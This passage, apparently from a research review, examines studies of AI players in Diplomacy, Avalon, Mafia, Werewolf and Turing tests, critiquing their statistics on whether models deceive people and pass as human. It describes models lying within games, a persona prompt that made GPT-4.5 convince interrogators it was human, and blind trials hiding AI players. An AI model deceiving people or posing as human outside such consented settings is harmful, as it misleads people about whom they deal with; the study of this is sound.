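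A more direct test would have Cicero play against people with and without its normal messages. The researchers who ran the 24 games planned five to ten more in which Cicero could communicate only about moves. That would be far too few to detect a moderate effect. If scores varied by about 28 points from game to game, as they seem to have done in Meta's trials, ten games of each kind would give a standard error of 12.5 points on the difference. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 250 games of each kind, or nearly two years at the league's pace. Switching Cicero's messages off on randomly chosen turns would provide many more comparisons per game, although players might treat it worse after a silent turn.

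## Language models among human players in Avalon and Mafia

Players of Avalon and Mafia do little except talk and vote, whereas Diplomacy players can win through their orders regardless of what they say. A win in Avalon or Mafia might therefore be better evidence of social skill, but it is still hard to interpret because players win or lose as a team, the two sides need different abilities, and the studies with human players are small.

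### How GRAIL decides whom to suspect

Rahimirad and colleagues published their Avalon program, GRAIL, in the 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. GRAIL uses a probabilistic model to estimate who is Evil and a language model to read the chat and write messages.

The probabilistic model is a factor graph, a network that connects unknown quantities (here, the players' roles) to the evidence and rules that constrain them. The evidence is who was in each quest's party, who voted for that party and whether the quest succeeded. A small neural network uses this evidence to estimate the probability that each player is Evil. The team trained it on the moves, but not the chat, from over 100,000 games on Avalon websites, though about 5,000 games would have been enough.

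The neural network judges each player separately, so its estimates ignore the rule that exactly two players are Evil. The graph enforces this rule by giving any other number a probability of zero. For each player i, it then compares the most likely pair of Evil players that includes i with the most likely pair that doesn't:

bᵢ = Mᵢ / (Mᵢ + M₋ᵢ)

Here bᵢ is GRAIL's belief that player i is Evil, Mᵢ is the highest score of any pair that includes i, and M₋ᵢ is the highest score of any pair that doesn't. A pair's score is the product of its members' odds of being Evil. Each member's odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the neural network's estimate of the probability that the member is Evil.

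Suppose the initial estimates that each of the five other players is Evil are 70% for Ann, 60% for Ben, 40% for Cal, and 20% each for Dee and Eli. The best pair is Ann and Ben, with a score of 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5. The best pair without Ann is Ben and Cal, with a score of 1. GRAIL's updated probability that Ann is Evil is therefore 3.5/(3.5 + 1), or 78%. Ben rises to 69% and Cal falls to 31%, because only two of the five can be Evil.

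The language model can adjust these beliefs only crudely. It processes the chat and outputs whether GRAIL's suspicion of a player should be higher, lower or the same. The program converts this output into a starting probability that the player is Evil of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5. If β is 0.1 and the output for Cal is "higher", the odds that Cal is Evil go up by half. This raises GRAIL's probability for Cal from 31% to 40% and lowers its probability for Ben from 69% to 60%. The team kept β near zero early in the game, when players have said little of value, and raised it later.

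A fixed rule turns GRAIL's beliefs into votes. After the first round, GRAIL approves a party only if it thinks every member is more likely to be Good than Evil. The language model never chooses a vote directly, so a persuasive player can influence GRAIL only by changing the model's answers about who looks suspicious.

In games against other programs, a version of GRAIL that ignored the chat and used the smallest Llama 3.1 model to write its messages won 75% of the time. The chat changed GRAIL's beliefs more in games against people, so conversation probably matters more in live mixed games than those simulations suggest.

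### Fifteen games against people

Rahimirad and colleagues recruited 44 college students for 15 sessions in a computer lab. In each game, two people played Evil, one person played Good, and AI players held the other three Good seats. In one session, a fourth AI player replaced a participant who didn't turn up. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, in random order.

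The Good team won 10 of its 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference has a p-value of 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. This is fairly good evidence that GRAIL was better than o4-mini, but GRAIL's win rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 85%.

The games had no comparison group in which four people played Good, so they can't show whether GRAIL did better than people would have in the same seats. The best evidence comes from individual votes. The team treated each vote on a party as a prediction of whether it contained an Evil player, and GRAIL's predictions were significantly better than those of both o4-mini and the human players. However, the people were novices, and GRAIL had learned from thousands of games.

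The trial was blind, so the researchers had to hide that each six-player game had only three human players. They ran two groups at once so that six people were always present. The team prompted the AI players to type like college students, and a script split their replies into short messages with delays of five to seven seconds. Some participants still noticed that they were talking to programs, but nobody distinguished GRAIL from o4-mini.

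After each game, participants rated the Good players on a five-point scale. Evil players rated the helpfulness of GRAIL's comments to the Good team at 3.88, the human Good player's at 3.57 and o4-mini's at 2.95. The human Good players gave GRAIL 3.69 and o4-mini 3.40, but with only 14 of these raters, the gap could easily be due to chance. When all the ratings were combined, GRAIL scored clearly higher than o4-mini. Its lead over people was significant for helpfulness but not for contribution to the team's success.

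These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants gave them after the game, and GRAIL's teams had won more often, which may have made its comments look wiser in hindsight. The Evil players also knew everyone's side from the start, so they could judge whether GRAIL's accusations were correct but not whether they would have found them convincing as Good players.

### Whose win was it?

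Approving a party takes four of the six votes, so three AI players who vote together can block any party and need only one more vote to approve one. The three GRAIL players had seen the same quests and used the same voting rule, so they probably agreed most of the time without having to persuade each other. Five rejections in a row give Evil the win, so they could not block parties forever, but they had far more control than a single player would.

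The researchers' games between programs suggest how much this matters. They started with a Good team of four copies of ReCon, an earlier Avalon program, and replaced all four, one at a time, with copies of GRAIL. Each result below comes from 20 games.

| GRAIL players on the Good team | Wins against Evil ReCon | Wins against Evil o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 25% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 65% |
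| 3 | 40% | 90% |
| 4 | 45% | 90% |

A single GRAIL player made almost no difference, and the big gains came only with two or three. The standard errors are as large as 11 points, so a moderate benefit from one player could have gone undetected. But if GRAIL were good at convincing its teammates, one copy should have helped more. Rahimirad and colleagues say that it often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively, and that several copies together tend to repeat themselves. Its 67% win rate is therefore mostly evidence that it catches liars and votes accordingly.

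Putting one GRAIL player on a team with three human Good players would test persuasion much better, because GRAIL would have to win over at least some of them to get anything approved.

### Deciding when to speak

Eckhaus and colleagues put only one AI player in each of their Mafia games, so it could not vote together with copies of itself. They ran 21 games with 64 people and 7 to 12 players per game. The human players knew that one player was an AI but not which one, and everyone got a new name for each game.

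The agent uses one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages. The first, the scheduler, repeatedly reads the chat and decides whether to send a message or wait. The second writes the message. If the agent has sent less than 1/n of the messages, where n is the number of players left, its prompt encourages it to talk. If it has sent more, the prompt encourages it to listen. The agent also waits one second per word to simulate typing. It doesn't revise the message while it waits, so it can post a reply after the conversation has moved on, as people often do.

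The agent sent an average of 4.28 messages per daytime phase, and people sent 4.54. Its pauses between messages were distributed similarly to theirs but varied slightly less. The similarity is partly due to the design, since the prompts push the agent towards an average number of messages. The experiment shows that a simple rule can produce a natural rhythm in a group chat, but it doesn't show that the model learned when speaking would help it win.

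Eckhaus and colleagues report that the agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as a bystander. But a bystander shares the result with about five others, so even a useless one will win fairly often. The study also has very little data on the agent as mafia, a role it would have had in only about five of the 21 games if roles were assigned at random.

After each game, people guessed which player was the AI, and 59.6% of their guesses were correct. That is roughly four times the 15% or so expected from random guessing, since the average game had about eight players, though the researchers interpret the result as a sign that players struggled to detect the AI. People could have gone by the content of the messages, since the agent's averaged 10.7 words and people's averaged 4.2. A simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision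 and recall) of 0.98. Once people knew which player was the agent, they rated it 3.19 out of 5 for its timing and 2.63 for how human it seemed.

The players who talked the most in a phase were much more likely to be voted out. Eckhaus and colleagues see this as a reason for the agent to avoid extremes. That may be right, but accused players also have more to say in their own defence, so suspicion could be causing the talking.

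### AI players on the lying side

Catching liars and lying well are different abilities. A Good player in Avalon can rely on logic and voting records to catch liars, but an Evil player has to give false reasons that fit those records.

*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested AI players on the side that has to lie. Participants played Avalon online in three randomised conditions with different numbers of AI agents on the Evil team. Evil teams with AI agents did far worse than fully human ones, and teams of one person and one AI agent did worst. The mixed teams' poor result is a reason not to judge how well a program lies by how often its team wins. Evil players in standard Avalon know who their partner is but can't talk privately, so they have to coordinate through what they say in front of everyone. A person and a program might each lie competently but coordinate badly.

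He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, asked which style of talking helps in Werewolf. They used a 70-item questionnaire to score language models from 0 (compliant) to 100 (persuasive), then had the models play eight-player games. Each game had two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who can check one player's role each night, and a witch who has one antidote and one poison. The werewolves won 10% of games in the two conditions where they came from the persuasive end of the scale, and 45% in two conditions where they were more compliant. The researchers conclude that an accommodating style helps a werewolf blend in.

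General ability may explain this pattern better. All the models scored between 86.0 and 94.6, so even the "compliant" ones were close to the persuasive end. Judging by the results for individual models, the two lowest scorers, GLM 4 and Doubao 1.5, appear to have been the werewolves in two conditions. They won 45% of games when GPT 3.5 and GPT 4.1 were the seer and witch, but only 20% when models from Anthropic and DeepSeek had those roles. With 20 games per condition, part of that drop could be chance. The werewolves that won only 10% were GPT 3.5 and GPT 4.1, which were old models by 2026, so their poor results may have had little to do with being too pushy.

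The study also included 20 games in which one person played with seven language models. When the person was on the good team, that team won 7 of 10 games, compared with 90% in the matching games between models. When the person was a werewolf, the werewolves won 8 of 10, compared with 45%. He, Huang and colleagues consider these results consistent with the pattern among the models. The results could equally mean that a person is better than a language model at fooling language models. Ten games are too few to decide, since the difference between 80% and 45% could be due to chance.

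Twelve of the 20 people recruited took part in these games. The researchers excluded anyone who completed the questionnaire too quickly or too slowly, and anyone who scored below 35 on it. The study was about compliance, but the score cutoff excluded the most compliant recruits.

The models' conversation also had too little substance to reveal much about persuasion. In one published game with a human villager, all seven models opened their first speech with one of two stock sentences about watching the votes and speeches. Six then named a suspect.

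### Which side has the easier job?

The balance between the sides varies so much that an overall win rate can mislead. In *CaM-Wolf*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested their own Werewolf agent and several older ones in seven-player games between programs. When the same GPT-4o agent played both sides, the werewolves won 72% of games and the villagers 28%. At that level of skill, a player would win 50% of games overall if they were a werewolf in half of them, but only about 41% if they were a werewolf in two out of seven, the normal share. In the eight-player games that He, Huang and colleagues ran between models, the good team won more often than the werewolves in every condition, so the side that has to lie doesn't always have the advantage.

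Zhang and colleagues also had 16 volunteers each play five games of a five-player version with four AI agents. The agents appeared as talking avatars, and software converted the volunteers' speech, expressions and gestures into text for the agents. CaM-Wolf won 46.8% of its games and people won 45.2%, a negligible difference in a sample of this size.

The researchers also counted how often the volunteers voted against each kind of agent. CaM-Wolf received 0.05 human votes per game, and the weakest agent received 0.88. These votes are a better measure of avoiding suspicion than wins are, because each vote is about one player. Low vote counts would be evidence of deception only in games where the agent was a werewolf, because a villager who avoids votes may be telling the truth.

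The figures are also hard to reconcile with the design. If the five kinds of agent appeared equally often, their averages would add up to about 1.6 human votes per game, but each game had only one person, who could add at most one vote. Either the weaker agents appeared less often or the researchers calculated the averages in some other way. Until it is clear which, the votes only weakly support the claim that CaM-Wolf convinced people it was trustworthy.

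### When a model reads the transcripts

The evidence that language models lie better than people comes from a study in which the two played in separate games. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, ran 35 Mafia games between GPT-4o agents and compared them with 28 older games between people recruited online. They asked another model, GPT-4-Turbo, to name the two mafia players from each transcript. It named at least one correctly in 52.3% of the transcripts from models and 58.6% of those from people. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blended in better and were therefore better at deception.

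The 6.3-point gap is too small to support this. The detector read each game several times, with the transcript cut off after a different day each time, which produced 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones. Even if these were all independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. Guessing was also slightly easier in the human games, which had fewer players on average. Subtracting the expected score from random guessing shrinks the gap to less than 4 points.

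It also doesn't hold for every day of the game, although the paper's abstract says that it does:

| Transcript up to | Model games: at least one mafia player named | Human games: at least one mafia player named |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |

The day 4 samples are tiny, so the reversal may be chance, but it shows how little data there is.

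The main problem is that no person had to decide whether to trust a language model, and a larger sample would not fix that. The detector's accuracy also depends on how the innocent players write. If ten copies of GPT-4o all write in the same cautious style, the mafia will be hard to pick out even if they lie badly. Among people, one of those mafia players might stand out immediately, as the agent that Eckhaus and colleagues built often did.

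The model games produced much longer transcripts than the human games, with about 29,500 words in a typical game compared with about 430. The models sent nearly four times as many messages as people did, and their messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people. Kao and colleagues considered whether the longer transcripts might have impaired the detector. They argue against this because its accuracy rose as it received more days of play. But each extra day also adds votes and eliminations, which could improve its accuracy even if it were processing the long conversation poorly.

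The studies that included people mostly suggest that language models are worse than people at deception. In the Princeton thesis, AI agents weakened the Evil teams. Rahimirad and colleagues found that GRAIL was less certain about who was Evil when the Evil players were human. They interpret this as a sign that people were better at deception than the language models GRAIL had faced.

Newer models may well lie better than these. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Mafia. He describes Evil players carrying out secret plans together and improvising bluffs, but they fooled only other models. Mirakhor's AmongUs-X experiments had already shown that impostors can win such games without lowering anyone's suspicion.

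### Millions of matches

A convincing live test would randomly assign one seat to a person or an AI player, keep the role the same, and compare the results. Teammates and roles would then balance out. Such a test would need far more games than any of these studies had. Researchers would need about 100 games with a person in the seat and 100 with an AI player to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in win rates.

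Game companies already have enough players to test language models in mixed games. The Chinese company Giant Network added language-model characters to its multiplayer horror game Supernatural Action Team in January 2026. According to TechNode's *Giant Network's Supernatural Action Team reimagines horror through Chinese folklore* (2026), these characters can hide their identities, gain players' trust over time and then betray them. The company says they took part in more than 25 million matches in the first week. An AI mode in Super Sus, Giant Network's social deduction game, has produced tens of millions more matches.

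These are the company's own counts, and the number of matches doesn't measure how often the characters fooled anyone. The players are also self-selected, since they chose a mode that advertises AI characters. A company may tune its characters to be fun rather than to win, because players who keep losing to a traitor might stop playing. If Giant Network randomly assigned the traitor's role to people and AI characters and published the results, one day of matches could measure the difference between them in that role far more precisely than all the studies in this section combined.

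## Whether players can tell which opponent is the program

Giant Network advertises its AI characters, so its players know they may face one. In most other trials, players can only guess which opponent is the program, if they know there is one at all. Their guesses show how well the program passes as human, an ability that some games exist only to measure. Their guesses also affect every other measurement, because people who think they have found the program may lie to it, ignore it or gang up on it. A score for strategy or persuasion then partly reflects how well the program passed as human.

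### Two-minute chats with strangers

In 2023 the company AI21 Labs put a game called "Human or Not?" online. It paired each visitor with either another visitor or a chatbot for two minutes of text chat, then asked which one they had talked to. *Human or Not* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month and made over 10 million guesses. Players took turns and had 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message, so each side usually sent only four or five.

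The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. Each had a character with a name, a job and a home town, and many made spelling mistakes. The software delayed the bots' replies to imitate typing. It also gave them local news and weather, because players often tried to expose them with questions about current events. Some bots left the chat if a player was offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, in 60% of games with a bot and in 73% of games with a person. These percentages imply that bots were the partner in (73 − 68)/(73 − 60), or about 38%, of games, and that players answered "bot" about 40% of the time. Guessing at random at that rate would have identified 40% of the bots, so the players' 60% is further above chance than Jannai and colleagues suggest when they describe it as not much higher than chance. The overall figure of 68% overstates the players' skill,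 since a player who answered "human" every time would have scored about 62%.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from which answer they tend to give. Let H be the share of bots that players call bots (the hit rate) and A the share of people that they call bots (the false-alarm rate). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(A)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(A)]

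where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is zero when players call bots and people "bot" equally often, and it grows as they get better at telling them apart. The bias, c, is positive when they are reluctant to answer "bot". For "Human or Not?", H is 60% and A is 27%, so d′ is 0.253 + 0.613, or about 0.87, and c is about 0.18. Players had a moderate ability to spot bots and leaned slightly towards answering "human". If they had all become more suspicious, they would have caught more bots and falsely accused more people, with no change in d′.

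Some of the people pretended to be bots, so even d′ depends on more than how human the bots seemed. Jannai and colleagues found that this was common, although they had tried to discourage it by not showing players what their partner had guessed. Each time a pretender was mistaken for a bot, the false-alarm rate rose and d′ fell. Players were probably better than the figures suggest at telling bots from people who weren't pretending.

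### A person for comparison

In theory, the three-party Turing test should be easier for the interrogator than judging one partner. With a d′ of 0.87, an unbiased judge of a single partner would be right about 67% of the time. A judge comparing a person with a bot would be right about 73% of the time. This second figure is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that falls below x.

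Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that interrogators picked GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human in 73% of rounds when the model was given a suitable prompt. The paper is the final version of an experiment they first reported in 2025.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers from the recruitment site Prolific. Each played eight five-minute rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The table gives the share of rounds in which interrogators mistook the machine for the human. The last column is from a later replication with 205 other online workers and 15-minute rounds. ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

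| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona at most once, so a few gullible people could not dominate its result the way a few regulars could in a Diplomacy league. The standard error on its 73% win rate is about 3 points. Results still depended heavily on the participant pool. Llama with the same persona won 65% of rounds with online workers but only 45% with undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students could test each other on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where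 to get lunch on campus.

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate depended largely on the persona, which told the model to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of rounds, although its instructions still described the test, told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and summarised recent news. The researchers chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so some of the credit for the 73% belongs to them. In UC San Diego's article about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. The persona's effect also means that players who spot a program in one trial might miss the same model with different instructions.

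Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This criterion gets easier to meet as the sample gets smaller. GPT-4.5 without the persona met it among the online workers by winning 42% of 76 rounds. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to guard against inattentive interrogators, and people did detect it, but that check doesn't make estimates from a small sample more precise.

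The 73% doesn't have this problem because it is far above 50%, but it isn't evidence that people and GPT-4.5 were indistinguishable. Interrogators would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed their verdicts, so there must have been a difference, which they misread. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a person. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

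Interrogators' expectations of machines also affected their choices. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Most asked about everyday life, opinions or feelings, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a trick such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions, though the people who did this may simply have been more skilled. Interrogators' knowledge of language models and how often they used chatbots had no consistent effect on their accuracy.

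The researchers ran the 15-minute replication to check whether five minutes was too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of rounds. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% among online workers could have come from the extra time or the change of model. Llama and ELIZA are a better comparison because both took part at both lengths. Llama's win rate fell by 9 points and ELIZA's by 11. Either drop could be chance, but together they are modest evidence that more time helps interrogators. Still, interrogators couldn't reliably pick the person over either language model, even after exchanging nearly three times as many messages.

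### Clues that people overlook

People can fail to spot a program because it writes just as people do, or because they look for the wrong signs. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They had people and GPT-5 answer questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Another 1,920 people then each read one story with two correct answers, one from a person and one from GPT-5. Half had to pick the human answer, and the other half had to pick the AI's.

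When people see two answers side by side, bias means a preference for the first or the second, and d′ again measures how well they can tell the answers apart once bias is removed. It was 0.77 (roughly 65% correct) for people looking for the AI's answer and 0.27 (roughly 55%) for people looking for the human one. In an earlier round with GPT-4's answers, the figures were 1.36 (roughly 75%) and 1.10 (roughly 71%).

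The gap between the two instructions is odd, because picking the AI's answer out of a pair also identifies the human one. Apparently people use different clues to look for a machine than to look for a person. Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators to find the person. If the same effect occurs in live chat, asking them to find the machine would have made the models look somewhat less convincing.

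The answers contained far more evidence of who wrote them than people used. A simple statistical model with 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones 92.5% of the time. GPT-5, acting as the judge, was right about 85% of the time or more. Zhao and colleagues found that people still tended to treat a long answer as a sign of AI. Length had been a good clue for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5, whose answers stood out for dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. People who often used chatbots were better at finding the AI's answer and relied more on these newer clues.

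This study is a poor guide to how GPT-5 would do as a disguised player, because nobody had told GPT-5 to imitate a person and readers couldn't ask it anything. But the study suggests that some of a program's success at passing as human may be temporary, because that success depends on people using outdated clues.

### Judging a conversation afterwards

Many researchers would like to measure detection from transcripts, which are easy to reuse. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how much accuracy is lost when people judge from transcripts. They had 109 undergraduates each read 50 of 500 conversations from an earlier two-party Turing test by Jones and Bergen. The original interrogators had judged 64.8% of these conversations correctly, and the readers judged 48.6% correctly. Readers judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time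 and real people only 58%.

A live interrogator can follow up on an evasive answer and notice how long a reply takes. But Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole 16-point gap to these advantages, because the interrogators were recruited from social media and the readers were students. The readers also had less at stake in each conversation and many conversations to read. They still identified ELIZA correctly 85% of the time and did badly mainly with the language models, which supports the view that live contact helps.

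The readers did worse on longer conversations. Rathi and colleagues suggest this happened because interrogators ended a chat early when they had made up their minds, so the short transcripts contained the most revealing exchanges. Anyone who studies detection from game logs will face a similar problem, because a conversation's length depends on what the players already suspect.

Software can identify the person much more accurately from the same kind of record. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) reused 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party test. The live interrogators had picked the person in 54.6% of these pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 picked the person in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, in 89.4%.

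The persona made AI witnesses harder for both people and language models to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of pairs where the AI witness had no persona and 59% where it had one. Live interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. The persona hardly affected GPTZero, but GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 always caught. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than machines in general. They also note that the best judges were newer than the witnesses and may have seen similar text in training, so they might do worse against current models.

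The transcripts therefore contain plenty of evidence that people miss, whether they are reading the conversation or taking part in it. The software also benefited from the questions of suspicious interrogators, which are rare in an ordinary game. If detectors do work on game chat, though, blind trials will become harder to run online, because a player could paste the conversation into a detector during the game and no longer be blind, without the organisers seeing it.

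### Cicero with and without a warning

A Diplomacy player talks to the program directly but isn't there to interrogate it. The Cicero team reported that no message in the 40 league games suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. After one game, a player mentioned in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead other players to discover that it was.

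That is good evidence that Cicero didn't give itself away in an obvious way. It is weaker evidence that nobody suspected anything, since a player could have had doubts and kept quiet. It also gives little indication of whether Cicero could have withstood questioning. According to Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, the team knew that Cicero wasn't ready to pass a Turing test if players could interrogate it, which was a reason not to tell them about it.

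In the 24 disclosed games reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, players guessed during the game whether each opponent was human. The researchers summarise these guesses with an F-score, which combines precision P (the share of accusations that are correct) with recall R (the share of real cases found):

F = 2PR/(P + R)

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* concludes that people can reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero. Players' average F-score for identifying it was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before scored higher.

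The figures may not support this, because the paper doesn't state whether the "real cases" are the Ciceros or the people. If they are the Ciceros, the players would have started at the level of coin tosses and finished at the level of someone who called every opponent Cicero. In a typical game, each person faced four Ciceros and two other people. Tossing a coin for each opponent would have given an F-score of about 0.57. Calling all six Cicero would have given a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, for an F-score of 0.80. Across the 24 games, this strategy would have scored between about 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how many people were in each game and how the researchers averaged the scores.

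A player who can partly tell Ciceros from people can even get a lower F-score than one who can't tell them apart at all. Suppose a player in the typical game accuses three of the four Ciceros and one of the two people. Precision and recall are both 0.75, so the F-score is 0.75, whereas accusing everyone would score 0.80. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could therefore reflect better detection, a growing readiness to answer "Cicero", or both. Hit rates and false-alarm rates for each turn would show which.

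If the "real cases" are the people, the result is much more impressive, because calling everyone human would score only 0.50 in the typical game and 0.81 would be well above any strategy that ignores the evidence. The players were not very confident. In the survey after the games, 29% of 42 respondents agreed that they could identify all the AI players and 33% disagreed.

Even if players did identify Cicero well, disclosure may not be the only reason. These games usually included several copies of Cicero, so a player could notice that several opponents wrote alike. Turns were also twice as long as in the league, and the repeated requests for guesses kept players thinking about the question. A single Cicero might be harder to find in a game where players had only received a warning. In the Mafia games run by Eckhaus and colleagues, the agent had no copies and players still identified it in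 nearly 60% of their guesses, but it was a much smaller model.

### How suspicion changes play

The people in the 24 games also marked each message they received as true or a lie. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet the software that checked promises against moves had found broken commitments about half as often in Cicero's messages to people as in people's messages to each other.

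The marks are better evidence of suspicion than of lying. Senders marked 45 of their 2,276 messages to other people as lies. Recipients marked five of those 45 (11%) as lies, along with 7% of the messages that senders hadn't marked. In signal detection terms, d′ was only about 0.25, so players could hardly tell lies from other messages when people sent them. There is little reason to think they did better with Cicero.

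Players may have distrusted Cicero because they took it for a program. They may also have distrusted it because its messages sometimes contradicted each other or its moves in ways the promise checker would miss. In the survey, 45% of respondents agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that AI players did. Comparing each player's marks before and after they identified a Cicero could help separate these explanations.

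People also lied more often to Cicero. They marked 5.3% of their messages to it as lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276), so the rate was about 2.7 times as high. The paper reports a sixfold difference, 3.7% against 0.6%, because it divides both counts by the total number of messages that people sent, 7,395. This overstates the difference, since people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other.

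*More Victories, Less Cooperation* suggests that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. They may instead have formed alliances with each other and lied to whoever they were attacking, which was usually Cicero. Either way, Cicero made its decisions with worse information than a human player would have received, which could have lowered its score for reasons unrelated to its skill.

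In the earlier league without messages, players knew a program was playing and tried to attack it. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, told Popular Science that the players had a lot of trouble finding it, and the program finished first. When players can see only moves, disclosing that a program is playing may do it little harm. It could even help, because players who attack the wrong suspect weaken one of the program's rivals.

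Conversation gives players many more clues, so disclosure could matter much more in the full game. If q is the probability that the other players identify the program, its expected score is

S = (1 − q) × S_hidden + q × S_identified

If nobody in Cicero's league identified it, its average score of 25.8% estimates only S_hidden, its score when unidentified. Suppose, for illustration, that in a league where players were told a program was taking part, they identified Cicero in half the games, and that its average fell to 10% in those games and stayed at 25.8% in the rest. Its overall average would drop to about 18%, not far above an equal share of 14.3%, without any change to the program.

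None of these Diplomacy trials measured S_identified directly, and there were no undisclosed games to compare with the 24 disclosed ones. A better experiment would put one program in every game and randomly vary what the players are told. Some groups would be told nothing, some that a program might be present, and some which country it was playing. The difference between the first and last groups would be the full effect of disclosure, and the middle group would show how much of that effect depends on players' ability to find the program.

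### Consent after the game

A blind trial avoids these distortions by withholding information that players might have wanted before they agreed to play. Cicero's opponents did not know which games included the program, so they could not decline a game for that reason. When Brown and colleagues revealed the program, they asked players for consent to publish their interactions with it and offered them direct contact with the researchers. Players could refuse publication, but by then they had already spent hours negotiating with the program.

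The harm was probably small, since players lost some league points at most. But they hadn't agreed to spend an evening with a machine, and some may have told it things they would only have told another person. Software removed personal information from messages before Cicero received them. Filters also blocked toxic language, though Brown and colleagues say the filters stopped most bad behaviour but not all.

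Asking for consent afterwards can also bias the sample of published conversations. Players who felt embarrassed or cheated may be the least willing to agree, so the published conversations could make the interactions look friendlier than they were. The league scores don't have this problem as long as they include every game.

The disclosed games were ethically simpler. The players in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* knew the purpose of the study, consented in advance and could withdraw at any time.

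As a compromise, DeepMind let players opt in to its trial of AlphaStar but didn't tell them which matches included the program. The same approach would work less well in Diplomacy, where anyone who has opted in can question their opponents to find the program. Researchers could instead ask players at the start of a season to agree to a study that withholds some details until it ends. Players would have a real choice and less reason to suspect a program, although those who refuse might differ from those who accept.

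Before revealing the program, researchers should ask players whether they suspected anyone, because people may later remember doubts they never had. The order matters even more in a small community, where a blind trial is hard to repeat. Cicero's opponents now know that an anonymous player on webDiplomacy may be a program, so a second trial with the same people would be less blind.

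## How people change when they play the program again

Most people in these trials were playing the program for the first time or couldn't tell that they had played it before. The league Cicero played in hid usernames, so even the person who played it eleven times had no reliable way to use what they had learned about it. If opponents can recognise an unchanged program and play it again, its score may still change.

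People can change in four ways. They can get better at the game itself, which helps them against any opponent. They can learn to spot the program, and then lie to it or avoid it. They can learn to exploit a weakness that human players don't share. Or they can learn to work with it, for instance by learning which offers it accepts, which may raise the program's score as well as their own. If a Diplomacy program averages 20% in one season and 15% in the next, we can't tell from the average alone whether its opponents got better at the game, learned to spot the program or found a weakness in it.

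### Two days of hunting impostors

*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied middle schoolers at a summer camp who played a text game called DoppelBot on two days. In each game, three students chatted under code names with three bots, each of which impersonated one of the students. Each bot ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, had its student's name, hobby and favourite animal, and copied the style of that student's messages. After every 100 seconds of chat, the students voted on who was a bot, and a majority vote removed a player.

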